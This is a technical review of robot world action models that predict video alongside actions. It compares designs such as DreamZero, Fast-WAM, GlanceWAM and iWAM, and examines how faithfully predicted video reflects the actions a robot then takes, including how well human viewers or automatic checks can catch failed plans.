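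DreamZero achieved 62.2% average progress on familiar types of task in environments and with objects absent from training, compared with 27.4% for the best VLA. On ten new types of task, the figures were 39.5% and 16.3%. A 5-billion-parameter version reached 21% on the easy pick-and-place tasks, compared with 50% for the full model. Ye and colleagues attribute the gap to visual errors that carry over into the actions. This explanation fits a policy whose actions depend on its video, but a larger network could also choose better actions for other reasons.

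The design limits what a person can check in advance. UniPi produced a video of the whole task before the arm moved, whereas DreamZero's video covers 1.6 seconds at a time. The robot also keeps moving while the network prepares the next chunk. A basic version took 5.7 seconds per chunk, but the optimized version takes about 0.15 seconds, which is too short for a person to approve each one. The software can also control the robot without converting the compressed video into visible frames.

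### Six ways to connect video and action

*What Matters in Designing World Action Models* distinguishes six dependency patterns, and *OpenWAM* (2026), a framework for building such models, defines most of them step by step. In all six, the network also receives the camera images and the instruction. The last column of the table shows what a viewer can infer from the predicted video under each pattern.

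| Pattern | How the network produces video and actions | What the video indicates about the actions |
|---|---|---|
| Unconditional | It generates both from the same inputs, and neither can affect the other | Only what the shared inputs make likely; a different video could not have changed the actions |
| Video to action | It finishes the video, then generates actions with the video as an input | The actions may follow the video, unless the network relies on its other inputs |
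| Action to video | It finishes the actions, then predicts what they will look like | The expected effects of actions already chosen, which the video cannot have guided |
| Bidirectional | Video and actions develop side by side and exchange information | The two are likely to agree, but their agreement does not show which shaped the other |
| Joint | It generates both as parts of a single output | Likely agreement again, while any influence on the actions came from an unfinished video |
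| Causally interleaved | Short pieces of video and action alternate in time order | A frame can have influenced only later actions, and may itself reflect earlier ones |

GR-1 is unconditional in this sense, UniPi and VERA go from video to action, and DreamZero is joint. The boundary between bidirectional and joint generation is blurred. *OpenWAM* defines joint generation as denoising video and actions simultaneously, with each able to attend to the other, which would cover both rows. One reasonable way to separate them is by whether video and actions pass through two communicating streams or a single shared one.

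Generating the video first seems best for inspecting a plan, because the video is complete before the network chooses any action, but the actions may still depart from what the video shows. The action stage usually learns from recordings. *OpenWAM* trains it with real video as input and substitutes generated video only when the robot runs. The generated video may contain errors absent from the training data, and these may lead to actions that don't match it.

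In the action-to-video pattern, the video predicts what a specific set of commands will do, so a person or program could use it to reject commands that seem likely to knock over a cup. The video doesn't show why the network chose those commands, and this check only works if the prediction is accurate. *OpenWAM* trains this video stage on real actions too, so an unusual generated action may have no close match in the training data. The network might then predict a routine success when the action would actually fail.

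*Can World and Action Modeling Benefit Each Other under Unified Causal Training?* (2026) points out that causal world action models let the video attend to actions, but that these actions are still noisy because the two are denoised jointly. Its method also trains the video predictor with clean actions, which improved the policy's action predictions. With clean actions, the video a viewer sees is a forecast of what particular commands would do, rather than commands the network had only partly worked out.

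### Finished frames and hidden video features

A person who watches UniPi's generated frames sees what its decoder received. Generating a finished video takes many denoising steps, however, and some policies save time by stopping earlier. Zhang and colleagues describe a type of world action model whose action decoder receives hidden features, the numbers inside the video network, instead of finished frames:

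$$f = H(u(o,l)), \qquad a \sim q(a \mid o, f)$$

Here $u$ is the video network, $H$ extracts some of that network's internal values $f$, and $q$ is the action decoder. Zheng and colleagues give VPP and VidMan as examples of policies that freeze a pretrained video predictor and train a small action module on its features.

In the fastest version of this design, the video network runs only once, on the current image, the instruction, and noise in place of the future frames. Its internal layers may compute useful information about how the scene will change, and the action decoder uses that information directly. This single run doesn't produce a recognisable video. To show one to a person, engineers have to run more denoising steps, and the action decoder never receives the result.

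Something similar happens within a single network in DreamZero-Flash, a fast mode of DreamZero. It takes one denoising step instead of four, so the only video the network can use when predicting actions is noise and the features computed from it. To prepare the network for this, Ye and colleagues add a final stage of training in which the video is usually much noisier than the actions. On a table-clearing task, ordinary DreamZero made 83% progress with four steps and 52% with one. DreamZero-Flash made 74% with one step. The uncertainty is about ten percentage points, so it may have lost little or nothing compared with ordinary DreamZero at four steps.

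The mathematics of flow matching shows why the video from a single step is a poor guide for a viewer. At the start, the video is pure noise $v_0$, which contains no information about the future. Training minimises squared error, so the best possible prediction is an average, and one full step gives

$$v_0 + \mathbb{E}[\,v_1 - v_0 \mid v_0, c\,] = \mathbb{E}[\,v_1 \mid c\,]$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ denotes the average over possible futures. Suppose the robot could grasp a cup by the handle with probability 0.7 or by the rim with probability 0.3. The result is a blend of the two compressed videos, weighted 70 to 30, which would probably look like a smear around the cup. With more steps, the network would produce a sharp video of one grasp. But if the action decoder used features from the first step, it chose its commands while both grasps were still possible. The sharp video could show the gripper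 on the rim while the arm reaches for the handle.

An error that first appears late in denoising, such as a distorted label on the cup, cannot have affected a decoder that used only early features. Those features may also encode the wrong position for the cup, even if later steps produce a convincing picture.

Zhang and colleagues add that hidden features may make it hard to tell whether a policy uses any information about the future. The features also describe the current scene. If every training scene with a cup and a shelf ended with the cup on the shelf, a decoder could learn to produce the movement that puts it there whenever both objects are present, without using any prediction.

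## Whether the predicted video shows what the robot then does

Researchers can test whether a video plan is accurate without knowing how the network connects its video to its commands. They draw predicted frames and an action chunk from the policy in one sample, execute the chunk from the same starting state, and compare the frames the camera records with the predicted ones. A simulator suits this test because it can restore the starting state exactly.

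A predicted video has to be tested using the actions sampled with it. Suppose the video shows the gripper lifting a cup by the handle, but the only recording available shows an operator lifting it by the rim. The prediction may still be accurate, because the actions sampled with it might well have taken the gripper to the handle.

### Scoring the match with PSNR

A common score for the comparison is the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR). A computer subtracts one image from the other pixel by pixel, squares the differences and averages them, which gives the mean squared error (MSE). The score is

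$$\mathrm{PSNR} = 10 \log_{10} \frac{M^2}{\mathrm{MSE}}$$

where $M$ is the largest possible pixel value, 255 in ordinary images. The unit is the decibel (dB), and higher is better. At 20 dB, the typical error is a tenth of the full brightness range.

NVIDIA's *Cosmos 3* (2026) describes such a test on a policy that predicts video and actions together, 32 steps (about two seconds) at a time. The policy learned only from the real-robot footage in DROID and was tested in RoboLab, a simulated benchmark of 120 tasks. The researchers executed each predicted chunk of actions in the simulator and compared the predicted video with the resulting video. The predictions scored 23.19 dB on a camera to the left of the robot, which corresponds to a typical error of about 18 brightness levels out of 255, and 17.33 dB on the wrist camera, which corresponds to about 35 levels.

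The NVIDIA researchers interpret this as strong consistency between video and actions. They note that the left-camera score is comparable to those of Cosmos 3's forward dynamics models, which scored between 23.24 and 26.04 dB on DROID. The comparison is loose because those models predicted 16 frames of real footage, while the policy predicted simulated scenes. The researchers attribute the lower wrist score to the camera's movement, which means the network has to predict parts of the scene that were not previously in view.

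The result is good evidence that the predicted arm moves roughly as the simulated one does. It is weaker evidence of whether the video shows the right outcome. The same policy completed only 39.7% of RoboLab tasks with the most specific instructions and 20.6% with vague ones. Its videos may have accurately shown the failed movements, or they may have shown successes that never happened, and the score would differ little between the two cases.

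A small example shows how the second case is possible. Suppose each frame has 256 by 256 pixels, and a block covers 12 by 12 of them. The video shows the block on a scale, but the gripper actually missed the block and left it on the table. The frame is wrong where it shows the block and where the block really is, which together make up 288 pixels, or 0.4% of the image. If each of those pixels is off by 80 levels and the rest of the frame is perfect, the PSNR is 33.6 dB. A video that showed the correct outcome but was 18 levels too bright everywhere would score much worse, at 23.0 dB. If a video already had as much error as Cosmos 3's left-camera video, failing to show the missed grasp would lower its PSNR from about 23.2 to 22.8 dB.

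Averaging over chunks hides such an error further, because many chunks contain no grasp. Most of the table and walls also stay the same for two seconds, so simply repeating the starting frame would match much of the image. The Cosmos 3 test has no such baseline, so it is unclear how much of the score comes from the background. Each chunk also starts from the simulator's true state, so errors in one prediction do not carry over into the next. This suits a closed-loop policy but does not measure the accuracy of a longer plan.

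Cheang and colleagues compared GR-2's videos with recordings from tabletop tasks, bin picking and CALVIN by eye, without a score. A person can notice a missed grasp that hardly affects PSNR. But GR-2 rarely failed on familiar tabletop tasks, so a network that always predicted success would also have matched those recordings nearly every time. GR-2's failures with unfamiliar objects, when it could not pick up a new shape or chose the wrong object, are more informative, but Cheang and colleagues do not report how often the video showed these failures in advance.

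### A stapler that stays on the table

*EVO-WAM* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured accuracy by task outcome instead of by pixels. Its method trains a world action model on its own generated videos and actions, so it needs a way to discard samples in which the two disagree. To produce a sample, the policy starts from one real image and continues from its own predicted frames and robot states until the task should be complete. It receives no new camera images along the way, so errors can build up for longer than in the Cosmos 3 test.

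In one sample, a policy based on Cosmos 3, before any of this self-training, was instructed to place a blue stapler on a scale in RoboTwin 2.0, a simulated benchmark for two-armed robots. The predicted video shows the stapler moving onto the scale. When the simulator executed the paired commands, the gripper moved toward the scale but failed to grasp the stapler. At step 120, about eight seconds in, the stapler is on the scale in the predicted frame, but the simulated scale is empty. The stapler was still on the table after the last of the 194 commands.

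Zhou and colleagues use a vision-language model as an automatic viewer, and it accepted the stapler video. The model first describes the objects and their positions without being given the instruction, then checks whether the scene satisfies the goal, whether the gripper has released the object, and whether the objects and the robot have kept their proper form. The video was legible and showed a success, so a person would probably have accepted it too.

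The second check runs an inverse dynamics model on the predicted video, with the robot's state and the instruction as extra inputs. A program compares the inferred commands with the ones the policy generated. It divides the sample into windows of up to 64 actions and calculates the error in each window as

$$e_k = \frac{1}{n_k d} \lVert \hat{A}_k - \tilde{A}_k \rVert^2$$

where $\hat{A}_k$ is the policy's actions in window $k$, $\tilde{A}_k$ is the inferred actions, $n_k$ is the number of actions and $d$ is the number of values in each action. The final score is the average over all windows, weighted by their length. For the simulated tasks, Zhou and colleagues set the threshold at a level that 90% of their calibration data would pass. Those data came from recordings of familiar tasks, in which the video and the actions belong together.

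The program rejected the stapler sample because the commands needed to produce the movement in the video differed too much from the commands in the sample. The sample scored 0.0063, above the threshold of 0.0042.

This check tests whether the movement and the commands agree, not whether the commands will work. An object can slip from the gripper even when the arm moves exactly as it does in the video. The score is also an average, so, as with PSNR, a short mismatch can be obscured. If a sample has five equal windows, four with an error of 0.002 and one with 0.011, the average is 0.0038 and the sample passes.

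Zhou and colleagues measured how reliable both checks were on 700 samples from seven tasks that were not in the policy's original training. They compared the checks' results with what happened when the simulator executed the commands.

| Samples | Commands succeeded | Commands failed |
|---|---|---|
| All 700 | 208 | 492 |
| Passed the visual check | 134 | 63 |
| Passed both checks | 92 | 15 |

Almost a third of the videos that passed the visual check came with commands that failed. The inverse dynamics check removed 48 of those 63 failures, so the share of accepted samples that succeeded rose from 68.0% to 86.0%. It also removed 42 samples whose commands had worked, which lowered the share of all successful samples that were accepted from 64.4% with the visual check alone to 44.2% with both checks.

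Zhou and colleagues caution that some failures may come from the simulator's physics rather than from a mismatch between video and actions. The simulator also ran each command sequence to the end, whereas the checks judged only the part up to where the task appeared complete. A closed-loop robot would correct some errors, so the failure rate of one in three applies to long plans made without new images.

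The mismatches limited how much the policy improved when it trained on the samples, because samples like the stapler one teach it to repeat commands that miss. The policy started with 26.9% success on the seven tasks. After four rounds of training on samples that had passed only the visual check, it reached 43.7%. Samples that had passed both checks raised it to 68.0%, and samples whose commands had succeeded in the simulator raised it to 72.7%. All three versions had the same number of training updates.

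### Whether failures begin in the video or in the commands

In the stapler case, the video showed the right outcome but the commands were wrong. Ye and colleagues describe the opposite pattern in DreamZero. The robot's movements closely matched the predicted video even when the behavior was poor, and they attribute most failures to errors in video generation rather than action prediction. They came to the same conclusion after adapting DreamZero to a second robot with about 30 minutes of data. For example, the video might show the gripper closing beside the cup, and the gripper would then do the same. Someone watching the video could stop the robot before that happened.

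Ye and colleagues base this claim on comparing videos with executions, and they don't break down the failures where they make it. They infer that a better video generator would directly improve the policy. The match between videos and executions does not establish this, because DreamZero computes video and actions together, and an error in features they share could make both wrong.

VERA's failures on basic instructions, which came mostly from its decoder, were more like the stapler case. Predicting video and actions together does not prevent this kind of failure, since the network that produced the stapler sample does so, as does DreamZero. The length of the prediction may matter more. DreamZero receives new camera images after every 1.6 seconds of video, whereas the stapler video had run for eight seconds on the network's own predictions.

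### Several futures from one starting point

Generation starts from random noise, so a policy can produce a different video each time it runs on the same image. In *World-Coherent Decoding*, Zhang, Ito and colleagues (2026) studied how much these videos vary in quality. They used LingBot-VA, a world action model that generates a short video and then decodes actions from it. They sampled several videos from the same history of images and measured how far each was from the real future in the network's compressed representation of the frames.

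The errors differed sharply between samples from the same starting point. Some of the worst videos contained objects that did not exist, implausible object motion or a gripper that drifted out of position. However, the errors do not measure accuracy alone, because only one real future followed each starting point, and a sample's own commands might have led to a different one.

A second measurement avoids this problem by comparing each executed sample's video with the result of its own actions. Zhang, Ito and colleagues averaged the mismatch over the first three chunks of each attempt and adjusted it for differences between tasks. Of the quarter of attempts with the smallest mismatch, 4.9% failed, compared with 21.2% of the quarter with the largest. An inaccurate video early in a task is therefore a warning sign, though most of the attempts with the least accurate videos still succeeded.

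The robot has to choose a sample before it can know the mismatch, so the method estimates it. At first, it uses surprisal, which measures how improbable a video is under the network's own learned distribution. During flow matching, the logarithm of the probability density $p$ changes as

$$\frac{d}{d\tau} \log p = -\nabla \cdot u$$

where $\tau$ measures progress from noise to video and $u$ is the velocity that the network predicts. The divergence $\nabla \cdot u$ is positive where neighboring paths spread apart, which thins out the probability between them. If the paths spread until they occupy twice the volume, the density halves and surprisal rises by $\log 2$, or about 0.69. The method adds up these changes along the path to each finished video.

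It also collects examples as the robot works. After each chunk, it stores some features of how the network generated the chosen video, together with the mismatch that the camera then revealed. A small additional network learns to predict the mismatch from the features. Once it has enough examples, its predictions replace surprisal. The method then executes the sample with the lowest value of

$$c_n = \lambda\, s^v_n + (1-\lambda)\, s^a_n$$

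$s^v_n$ is the video score of sample $n$, and $s^a_n$ is a score for its actions, based on how much they changed during denoising. Both scores are relative to the other samples in the group. The weight $\lambda$ decreases when the last video was less accurate than usual. If the video's mismatch was twice the running average, $\lambda$ falls to half its normal value.

This selection raised success from 55.8% to 60.9% on a difficult version of RoboTwin, using a base model trained on few varied scenes. On the longest tasks, success rose from 30.0% to 46.4%. Selection made little difference to a more thoroughly trained model, which improved from 91.6% to 92.3%.

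Surprisal alone gave 55.4%, no better than taking a single sample, while the learned prediction of mismatch alone gave 59.3%. This suggests that a video can be typical of what the network generates without being accurate, and that records of past mismatches are more useful than surprisal. The differences are uncertain, though, because choosing at random among several samples should work as well as taking just one, but it scored 53.5%, 2.3 points lower.

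### What a viewer can catch before the robot moves

A person watching the video can catch a visibly wrong plan without knowing anything about the commands. Zhou and colleagues' generated samples for a real robot include a blue duck placed in the pink bowl instead of the blue one, bowls stacked in the wrong order, and an air-fryer drawer that becomes badly distorted as the bread goes in. In another generated sequence, a yellow block disappears after the arm passes in front of it.

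This kind of screening is worth doing. The commands worked in 29.7% of all 700 simulated samples, but in 68.0% of those that passed the visual check. A person who judged as well as the vision-language model would have got the same improvement. Zhou and colleagues did not test human viewers, who might be better at spotting subtle errors.

If the video showed no sign of the stapler failure, nobody could have detected it by watching. The fault was in the commands, so finding it requires a check that uses them. The most direct check is to execute the commands in a simulator, but this requires an accurate simulation of the robot's surroundings. An inverse dynamics check does not need a simulation, but its results can be close to the threshold. It rejected one real-robot video of bowl stacking with a score of 0.00817 against a threshold of 0.00811. The method does not execute rejected samples on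 the robot, so nobody knows whether those commands would have failed.

A viewer would also reject some plans that would have worked. The visual check did not accept the video in 74 of the 208 samples with successful commands. The vision-language model may have misclassified some of these videos, and others may not have shown the task being completed, even though the commands would have completed it.

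A person's approval applies only to the video they watched. If the software generates another from the same image, the new video may be much less accurate, and its commands may differ.

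## Whether policies need to generate the future at run time

Video prediction can help a robot policy in two ways. Training a network to predict video may improve its internal features, which may come to reflect, for example, how a cup moves when a gripper pushes it. Generating the future while the robot acts may also help the policy anticipate where the task is heading. Learning to predict images improved GR-1's commands even though the commands could not use the predicted images, so the training benefit can occur without the second one.

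Only run-time foresight makes the predicted future part of the decision. The training benefit lies in the network's weights, so after training the policy can choose commands without predicting any frames. Yuan and colleagues write such a policy as

$$p(a \mid o, l) = p(a \mid z(o,l))$$

where $z(o,l)$ stands for the features that the video network computes from the current image and the instruction. The formula contains no predicted video $v$, so no predicted video can affect the commands. Run-time generation is therefore necessary for a faithful video plan, though not sufficient.

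### Fast-WAM: predicting video only during training

Yuan and colleagues built Fast-WAM to separate the two benefits. It combines Wan2.2, a pretrained video generator with 5 billion parameters, with a 1-billion-parameter action network. During training, the model processes tokens for the current image, noisy future frames and noisy actions. Future-frame tokens and action tokens can both attend to the current image and to tokens of their own kind, but action tokens cannot attend to the future frames.

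The current-image tokens attend only to one another, so information about the future cannot reach the actions through them. Engineers can therefore delete the future frames at run time without changing the actions.

The training loss is

$$L = L_{\text{action}} + \lambda L_{\text{video}}$$

where each term is a flow-matching error like DreamZero's and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the video term. As in GR-1, the video loss can still improve the actions during training, here through the weights that process the current image.

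Yuan and colleagues compared Fast-WAM with three variants. The first denoises video and actions together, the second generates the video first and then the actions, and the third keeps Fast-WAM's design but removes the video loss. The table gives average success on RoboTwin 2.0 and on LIBERO, a simulated benchmark with 40 tasks.

| Version | Future frames at run time | RoboTwin | LIBERO |
|---|---|---|---|
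| Fast-WAM | None | 91.8% | 97.6% |
| Joint | Denoised with the actions | 90.6% | 98.5% |
| Video-then-action | Generated before the actions | 91.3% | 98.0% |
| No video loss | None | 83.8% | 93.5% |

Removing the video loss lowered scores by 8.0 points on RoboTwin and 4.1 on LIBERO, while removing run-time generation changed them by about one point at most. Yuan and colleagues conclude that the main value of video prediction may come from training. The version without the video loss still starts from the pretrained generator, so its lower scores measure only the value of continuing to train video prediction on robot data.

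Another experiment tested towel folding on a real robot, using 60 hours of demonstrations. The version without the video loss succeeded in only 10% of trials. The other three versions performed similarly, though video-then-action had the highest success rate of the three and Fast-WAM had a shorter completion time. The VLA π0.5, pretrained on robot data, did better than all four versions on both measures.

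Speed is the main practical reason not to generate video at run time. If generation takes $K$ denoising steps, the joint version needs about $K(C_{\text{video}} + C_{\text{action}})$ of compute per action chunk, where each $C$ is the compute needed to run one network once. Fast-WAM needs $C_{\text{image}} + K C_{\text{action}}$, because it runs the video network only once, on the current image. The saving is large because the video network is bigger than the action network and future frames require many more tokens than actions. With ten steps, Fast-WAM took 190 ms per chunk, compared with 810 ms for video-then-action. A gripper moving at 20 cm per second would travel about 4 cm in 190 ms and 16 cm in 810 ms.

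The versions have similar averages but differ greatly on some tasks. Fast-WAM pressed a stapler successfully in 93.5% of trials across clean and randomized scenes, compared with 51% for the joint version and 53.5% for video-then-action. Fast-WAM also did much better than both at placing a can in a basket, and much better than the joint version at opening a microwave. On the other 47 RoboTwin tasks, both versions that generate video beat Fast-WAM by about one percentage point on average. There is no independent reason to exclude those three tasks, but the similar overall averages do not show that generating video makes no difference.

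### GlanceWAM: one future frame, prepared in the background

Wang, An and colleagues (2026) argue in *GlanceWAM* that policies should still predict the future but don't need to generate a new video for every action chunk. Their policy generates a single "lookahead" frame of the scene about three seconds ahead and uses it for about four consecutive chunks of 0.8 seconds each. The lookahead shows roughly where the arm and objects should end up, and the action network computes the movement.

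The lookahead frame gets closer in time as the robot moves, going from 3.0 seconds ahead to 1.4 seconds ahead after two chunks. To prepare the action network for this, training gives it a real frame from a random time up to three seconds ahead, along with the exact time difference. A separate part of the training teaches the video network to generate the frame three seconds ahead. An attention mask hides the real lookahead frame from the video network so that it can't copy the future instead of predicting it. Success fell to 47.0% when Wang and colleagues trained a version without the mask.

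At run time, a background process generates the next lookahead while the arm executes the current actions. Generating a lookahead took about 479 ms with ten denoising steps, or 145 ms with one, but producing a chunk of actions took only 48 ms because the action network could use the previous lookahead. The lookahead stays compressed, and engineers convert it to an image only for display.

The main test used RoboCasa, a benchmark of 24 simulated kitchen tasks, with layouts and objects absent from training. A policy with the same video network and training data but no lookahead succeeded in 64.4% of 1,200 trials, while the full GlanceWAM reached 72.2%. Adding the lookahead accounted for 7.1 points of this 7.8-point gain, and reading features at several depths of the network accounted for the other 0.7. The simulator paused while the policy generated each lookahead. In a separate test without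 the pause, success changed by only half a point.

Wang and colleagues also tested whether the trained policy relied on the lookahead. When they replaced all the lookahead's tokens with zeros, success fell from 71.5% to 61.6%, below that of the policy trained without a lookahead. In 12 example scenes, they replaced small patches of the lookahead with the matching parts of the current image. The policy's actions changed most when the patch covered the gripper interacting with an object, such as the edge of a cabinet door. The patch test is better evidence that the policy uses the lookahead's content, because zeros might lower success just by being unusual inputs.

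On a real robot, GlanceWAM averaged 79.2% over five tasks, compared with 69.6% for π0.5 and 48.0% for Fast-WAM. GlanceWAM and Fast-WAM differ in much more than run-time generation, so the RoboCasa comparison is better evidence of what the lookahead contributes. Wang and colleagues measured Fast-WAM's latency at 91.5 ms on their own hardware with optimized software, so the 190 ms and 48 ms figures are not directly comparable.

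### Why the results differ

Fast-WAM already succeeds in 97.6% of LIBERO trials, so no method could improve on it by more than 2.4 points. RoboCasa leaves much more room for improvement, and its test kitchens differ from those in training. RoboTwin randomizes its test scenes, but Yuan and colleagues' training data included 25,000 demonstrations from randomized scenes.

*What Makes World Action Models Generalize?* (Zhou, Ni and colleagues, 2026) compares the two designs in more demanding conditions. It uses Fast-WAM's networks and training settings and changes only whether the action tokens can attend to future-frame tokens. Both versions learned to predict video during training.

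| Test | With access to the future | Without access |
|---|---|---|
| Standard LIBERO | 97.8% | 96.9% |
| LIBERO-Plus, with changes to the scene, camera, robot or instruction | 67.7% | 53.8% |
| LIBERO with 10 demonstrations per task | 97.0% | 88.5% |
| Tasks absent from training | 6.3% | 2.1% |
| Tasks seen in training only as video without actions | 69.9% | 5.9% |

Access to the predicted future makes almost no difference on the standard test, as Yuan and colleagues found, but policies with access do better on every other test. The last row is the most relevant to learning from unlabeled video. Both video networks learned from videos of the new tasks, but this helped the robot only when its actions could draw on the predicted future. The amount of data also matters on RoboTwin. Yuan and colleagues trained on about 550 demonstrations per task and found Fast-WAM slightly ahead. With ten demonstrations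 per task, Zhou, Ni and colleagues measured 35.0% for the joint version and 4.8% for Fast-WAM.

Other groups also found that Fast-WAM scores low on LIBERO-Plus. Zhao, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Faster-WAM*, measured 49.1% for Fast-WAM and 73.6% for their own policy, which conditions its actions on features of the future. The two were much closer on standard LIBERO, at 97.6% and 99.0%. Faster-WAM also changes how the video and action networks exchange information, so its gain does not come from future features alone.

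RelayWAM, the policy in *Making Future-Predictive Representations Actionable*, processes only the current image at run time, as Fast-WAM does, but adds a small set of layers that pass information from the video network to the action network. It reached 72.0% on LIBERO-Plus, compared with 51.5% for Fast-WAM. Fast-WAM's weakness may therefore come partly from how its action network uses the video features. Zhou, Ni and colleagues claim that policies must model the future at run time. This holds for the designs they compared, but RelayWAM's result suggests that it is not a general rule.

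How far ahead the policy looks probably matters as well. GlanceWAM succeeded in 66.3% of RoboCasa trials with a lookahead of 1.4 seconds and in 71.6% with one of 3.0 seconds. The best version without a lookahead reached 65.7%, so the shorter lookahead added almost nothing. Yuan and colleagues' comparison did not test a more distant goal, because their variants generated video only for the duration of one 32-action chunk, which lasts a second or two at common control rates.

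The training procedure can also change the result. *iWAM* (Kapoor, Sobol Mark and colleagues, 2026) compared Fast-WAM with a video-then-action policy on LIBERO-PRO, which alters the objects, starting positions and instructions in LIBERO. When the video and action networks were trained together, video-then-action led 51.6% to 44.5%. When the video network was trained first and then frozen, the lead narrowed to 3.1 points, 54.4% to 51.3%. Training on a narrow set of robot actions can apparently damage what the video network learned in pretraining, so part of the difference attributed to foresight may come from how well each procedure preserves that knowledge.

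### Keeping information about the future without producing frames

As with DreamZero-Flash, a policy can use predictions at run time without finishing a video. Zhou, Ni and colleagues ran a trained joint policy's video network for only the first of ten denoising steps. On one group of LIBERO tasks, this single pass beat the policy without future tokens by 8 to 90 percentage points, depending on the test. The other nine steps added at most 1.8 points and sometimes reduced success.

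The future-frame tokens contained only random noise at that first step, so the benefit came from the features the video network computed as it began to remove the noise. Zhou, Ni and colleagues built the Simple-WAM policy around this single pass. Simple-WAM took 74.7 ms per chunk, compared with 286.9 ms for the joint version and 62.0 ms for Fast-WAM. *Foresight Without Seeing* (2026) describes a similar design in which the action network uses hidden features for future frames that the system never turns into video.

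As shown earlier, an ordinary flow-matching network's best single-step prediction from pure noise is an average over the possible futures, whatever the noise sample. Kapoor and colleagues designed iWAM to keep information about a specific future in a single pass.

Their method relies on the fact that a complete flow from noise to video is reversible, so each noise sample corresponds to a particular future. The network learns a flow map, which jumps directly between two points on this path:

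$$z_s = z_t + (s-t)\,u_{t \to s}(z_t, c)$$

Here $z_t$ is the partly noisy video at time $t$, $c$ is the current image and instruction, and $u_{t \to s}$ is the average velocity between times $t$ and $s$. Time 1 is pure noise and time 0 is clean video, the reverse of DreamZero's convention. If a robot is about to pick up a cup, one noise sample might lead it to grasp the handle and another to grasp the rim. Because the average velocity covers the whole path, a single calculation can distinguish the two grasps.

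Kapoor and colleagues train the flow map, then freeze it. To train the action network, they run the flow map in reverse on a recorded future to find the matching noise. They run the video network forward once from that noise and give its internal features to the action network, which learns to produce the recorded actions. At run time, the system draws random noise, runs only the forward pass, and uses the features without producing the frames.

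Matching the noise to the recorded future keeps the training examples consistent. With unrelated noise, the features might represent grasping the rim while the recorded actions grasp the handle. The action network would then learn that the features are unreliable. A version trained with unrelated noise matched the video-then-action policy on LIBERO-PRO but succeeded in less than 3% of simulated trials after training on DROID, the varied real-robot dataset. The researchers attribute this partly to the greater variety of possible futures in DROID.

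In simulated environments unlike those in training, iWAM trained on DROID succeeded in 93.3% of trials, compared with 96.7% for video-then-action and 9.2% for Fast-WAM. On a real robot, with 60 trials each, a faster version of iWAM succeeded in 85.0% of trials, video-then-action in 80.0% and Fast-WAM in 13.3%. The faster version had about one sixth of video-then-action's latency. Fast-WAM often started a task but did not finish it. For example, it put at least one block in a bowl in 80% of trials but never put in all three.

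The difference on DROID is much larger than the differences on LIBERO, though foresight may not account for all of it. In the main comparison, Fast-WAM and iWAM used separately trained video networks. When Kapoor and colleagues gave Fast-WAM the same frozen video network as iWAM, its success rate in simulation fell to 1.7%, so a weaker video network does not explain the gap. However, iWAM and video-then-action used strong guidance to make the video follow the instruction, and Fast-WAM had no equivalent setting. The lack of guidance may have contributed to the gap, since many of Fast-WAM's failures involved moving the wrong object.

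### What remains for a person to read

Fast-WAM produces no video plan when it acts. Engineers could still run its video network on the same image and show the result to an operator, but that video would not be evidence of how the policy produced its actions, because the action network never received it. If two grasps were possible, the video could show one while the action network output commands for the other.

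Finding information about the future inside the network does not solve this problem. *Making Future-Predictive Representations Actionable* used linear probes, simple models that predict a quantity from a network's internal values, to recover future changes from Fast-WAM. The probes were more accurate on deeper layers. The paper then erased the part of this information that the recorded actions and robot state could not explain. This changed Fast-WAM's actions less than drawing new random noise did. Fast-WAM therefore encodes details of the future that barely affect its actions, although the test does not rule out that it uses information more closely tied to the actions.

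GlanceWAM offers more to inspect, because engineers can convert the lookahead given to the action network into an image. The image shows a future scene but not the movements leading to it, and it may omit important details. In one real-robot task, a 3 cm cube covered only one or two tokens, too few to show whether the fingers were aligned with it. Most failures on that task occurred at the final grasp.

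Making the predicted image easier to read can mean that it is no longer the image the policy used to choose its action. GlanceWAM succeeded in 71.2% of trials with one denoising step and 71.5% with ten, although the arm and the object looked smeared in the single-step image. An engineer who wanted speed could use one step for control and ten for display, but the operator would then see a sharper image than the action network received.

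iWAM's features correspond to a particular future, so engineers could generate a video from the same noise sample. This would be more relevant than a video from new noise, but the learned flow map is approximate and the action network would still not have received the finished frames. Kapoor and colleagues did not test whether such videos match the robot's subsequent movements.

Interventions offer a more direct test for policies that generate a future before acting. *What Matters in Designing World Action Models* reports that the order of events in the generated future affected actions far more than the exact visual content did.

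## What happens when the predicted future is altered inside a running policy

Zhou, Ni and colleagues found that policies with access to a predicted future do better in unfamiliar conditions than policies without it. This does not establish that the robot's actions follow the prediction. Changing the prediction while the policy runs tests this more directly, because the policy's weights, camera image and instruction stay the same.

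### Why separately trained policies cannot settle the question

*What Matters in Designing World Action Models* contains both kinds of evidence. A team led by Samsung built six policies in Fast-WAM's framework, one for each dependency pattern between video and action, and trained them independently with matched settings. It then compared two pairs of policies that differ mainly in whether the action tokens can read the future video. The tokens can do so in the joint and bidirectional policies, but not in the unconditional and action-to-video ones.

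The table gives the difference in success rate, in percentage points, between the policy with access and the one without. RoboCasa-GR1 is a set of 24 simulated tabletop tasks for a humanoid robot. Its test conditions match its training conditions, unlike in LIBERO-Plus.

| Pair | RoboCasa-GR1, in distribution | LIBERO-Plus, out of distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Joint against unconditional | −2.33 | +16.14 |
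| Bidirectional against action-to-video | −4.00 | +14.93 |

The causally interleaved policy scored highest of the six on LIBERO-Plus, at 77.33%. A variant outside those six, which still generates frames in time order but lets every action depend on the whole predicted video, reached 79.84%. The team infers that generating the video in order matters more than strictly alternating video with action.

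The team acknowledges that these comparisons cannot establish whether the generated future affects the actions at run time. One reason is that access to the future also changes training. When action tokens can read future-frame tokens, training to reduce action errors also updates the weights that process those frames. The same weights process the current image, so the policy may learn to represent that image better and do well in new scenes without relying on its prediction. Another reason is that two training runs can differ by chance.

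*Utility-WAM* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by training one network to act both with and without access to the future video, so access can be switched off without changing the weights. Access raised average success on LIBERO from 97.4% to 98.2% and lowered it on RoboTwin from 91.9% to 91.1%. On 26 of the 50 RoboTwin tasks, success changed by at most one percentage point.

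A few tasks changed far more. Access to the future lowered success by 54 points on pressing a stapler and by 34 points on placing a can in a basket. Fast-WAM's video-generating versions also did badly on these two tasks. On LIBERO's long tasks, access to the future raised success by 2.4 points. Because the weights were the same in both settings, access to the future must have caused the large drops, which would not show in a comparison of averages.

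Zhang, Lin and colleagues also consider how much the future changes each action. Let $\hat a_0$ be the action without the future, $\Delta a$ the change that the future causes, and $a$ the action in a recorded demonstration. For a single number, the resulting reduction in squared error is

$$u = 2\,(a - \hat a_0)\,\Delta a - (\Delta a)^2$$

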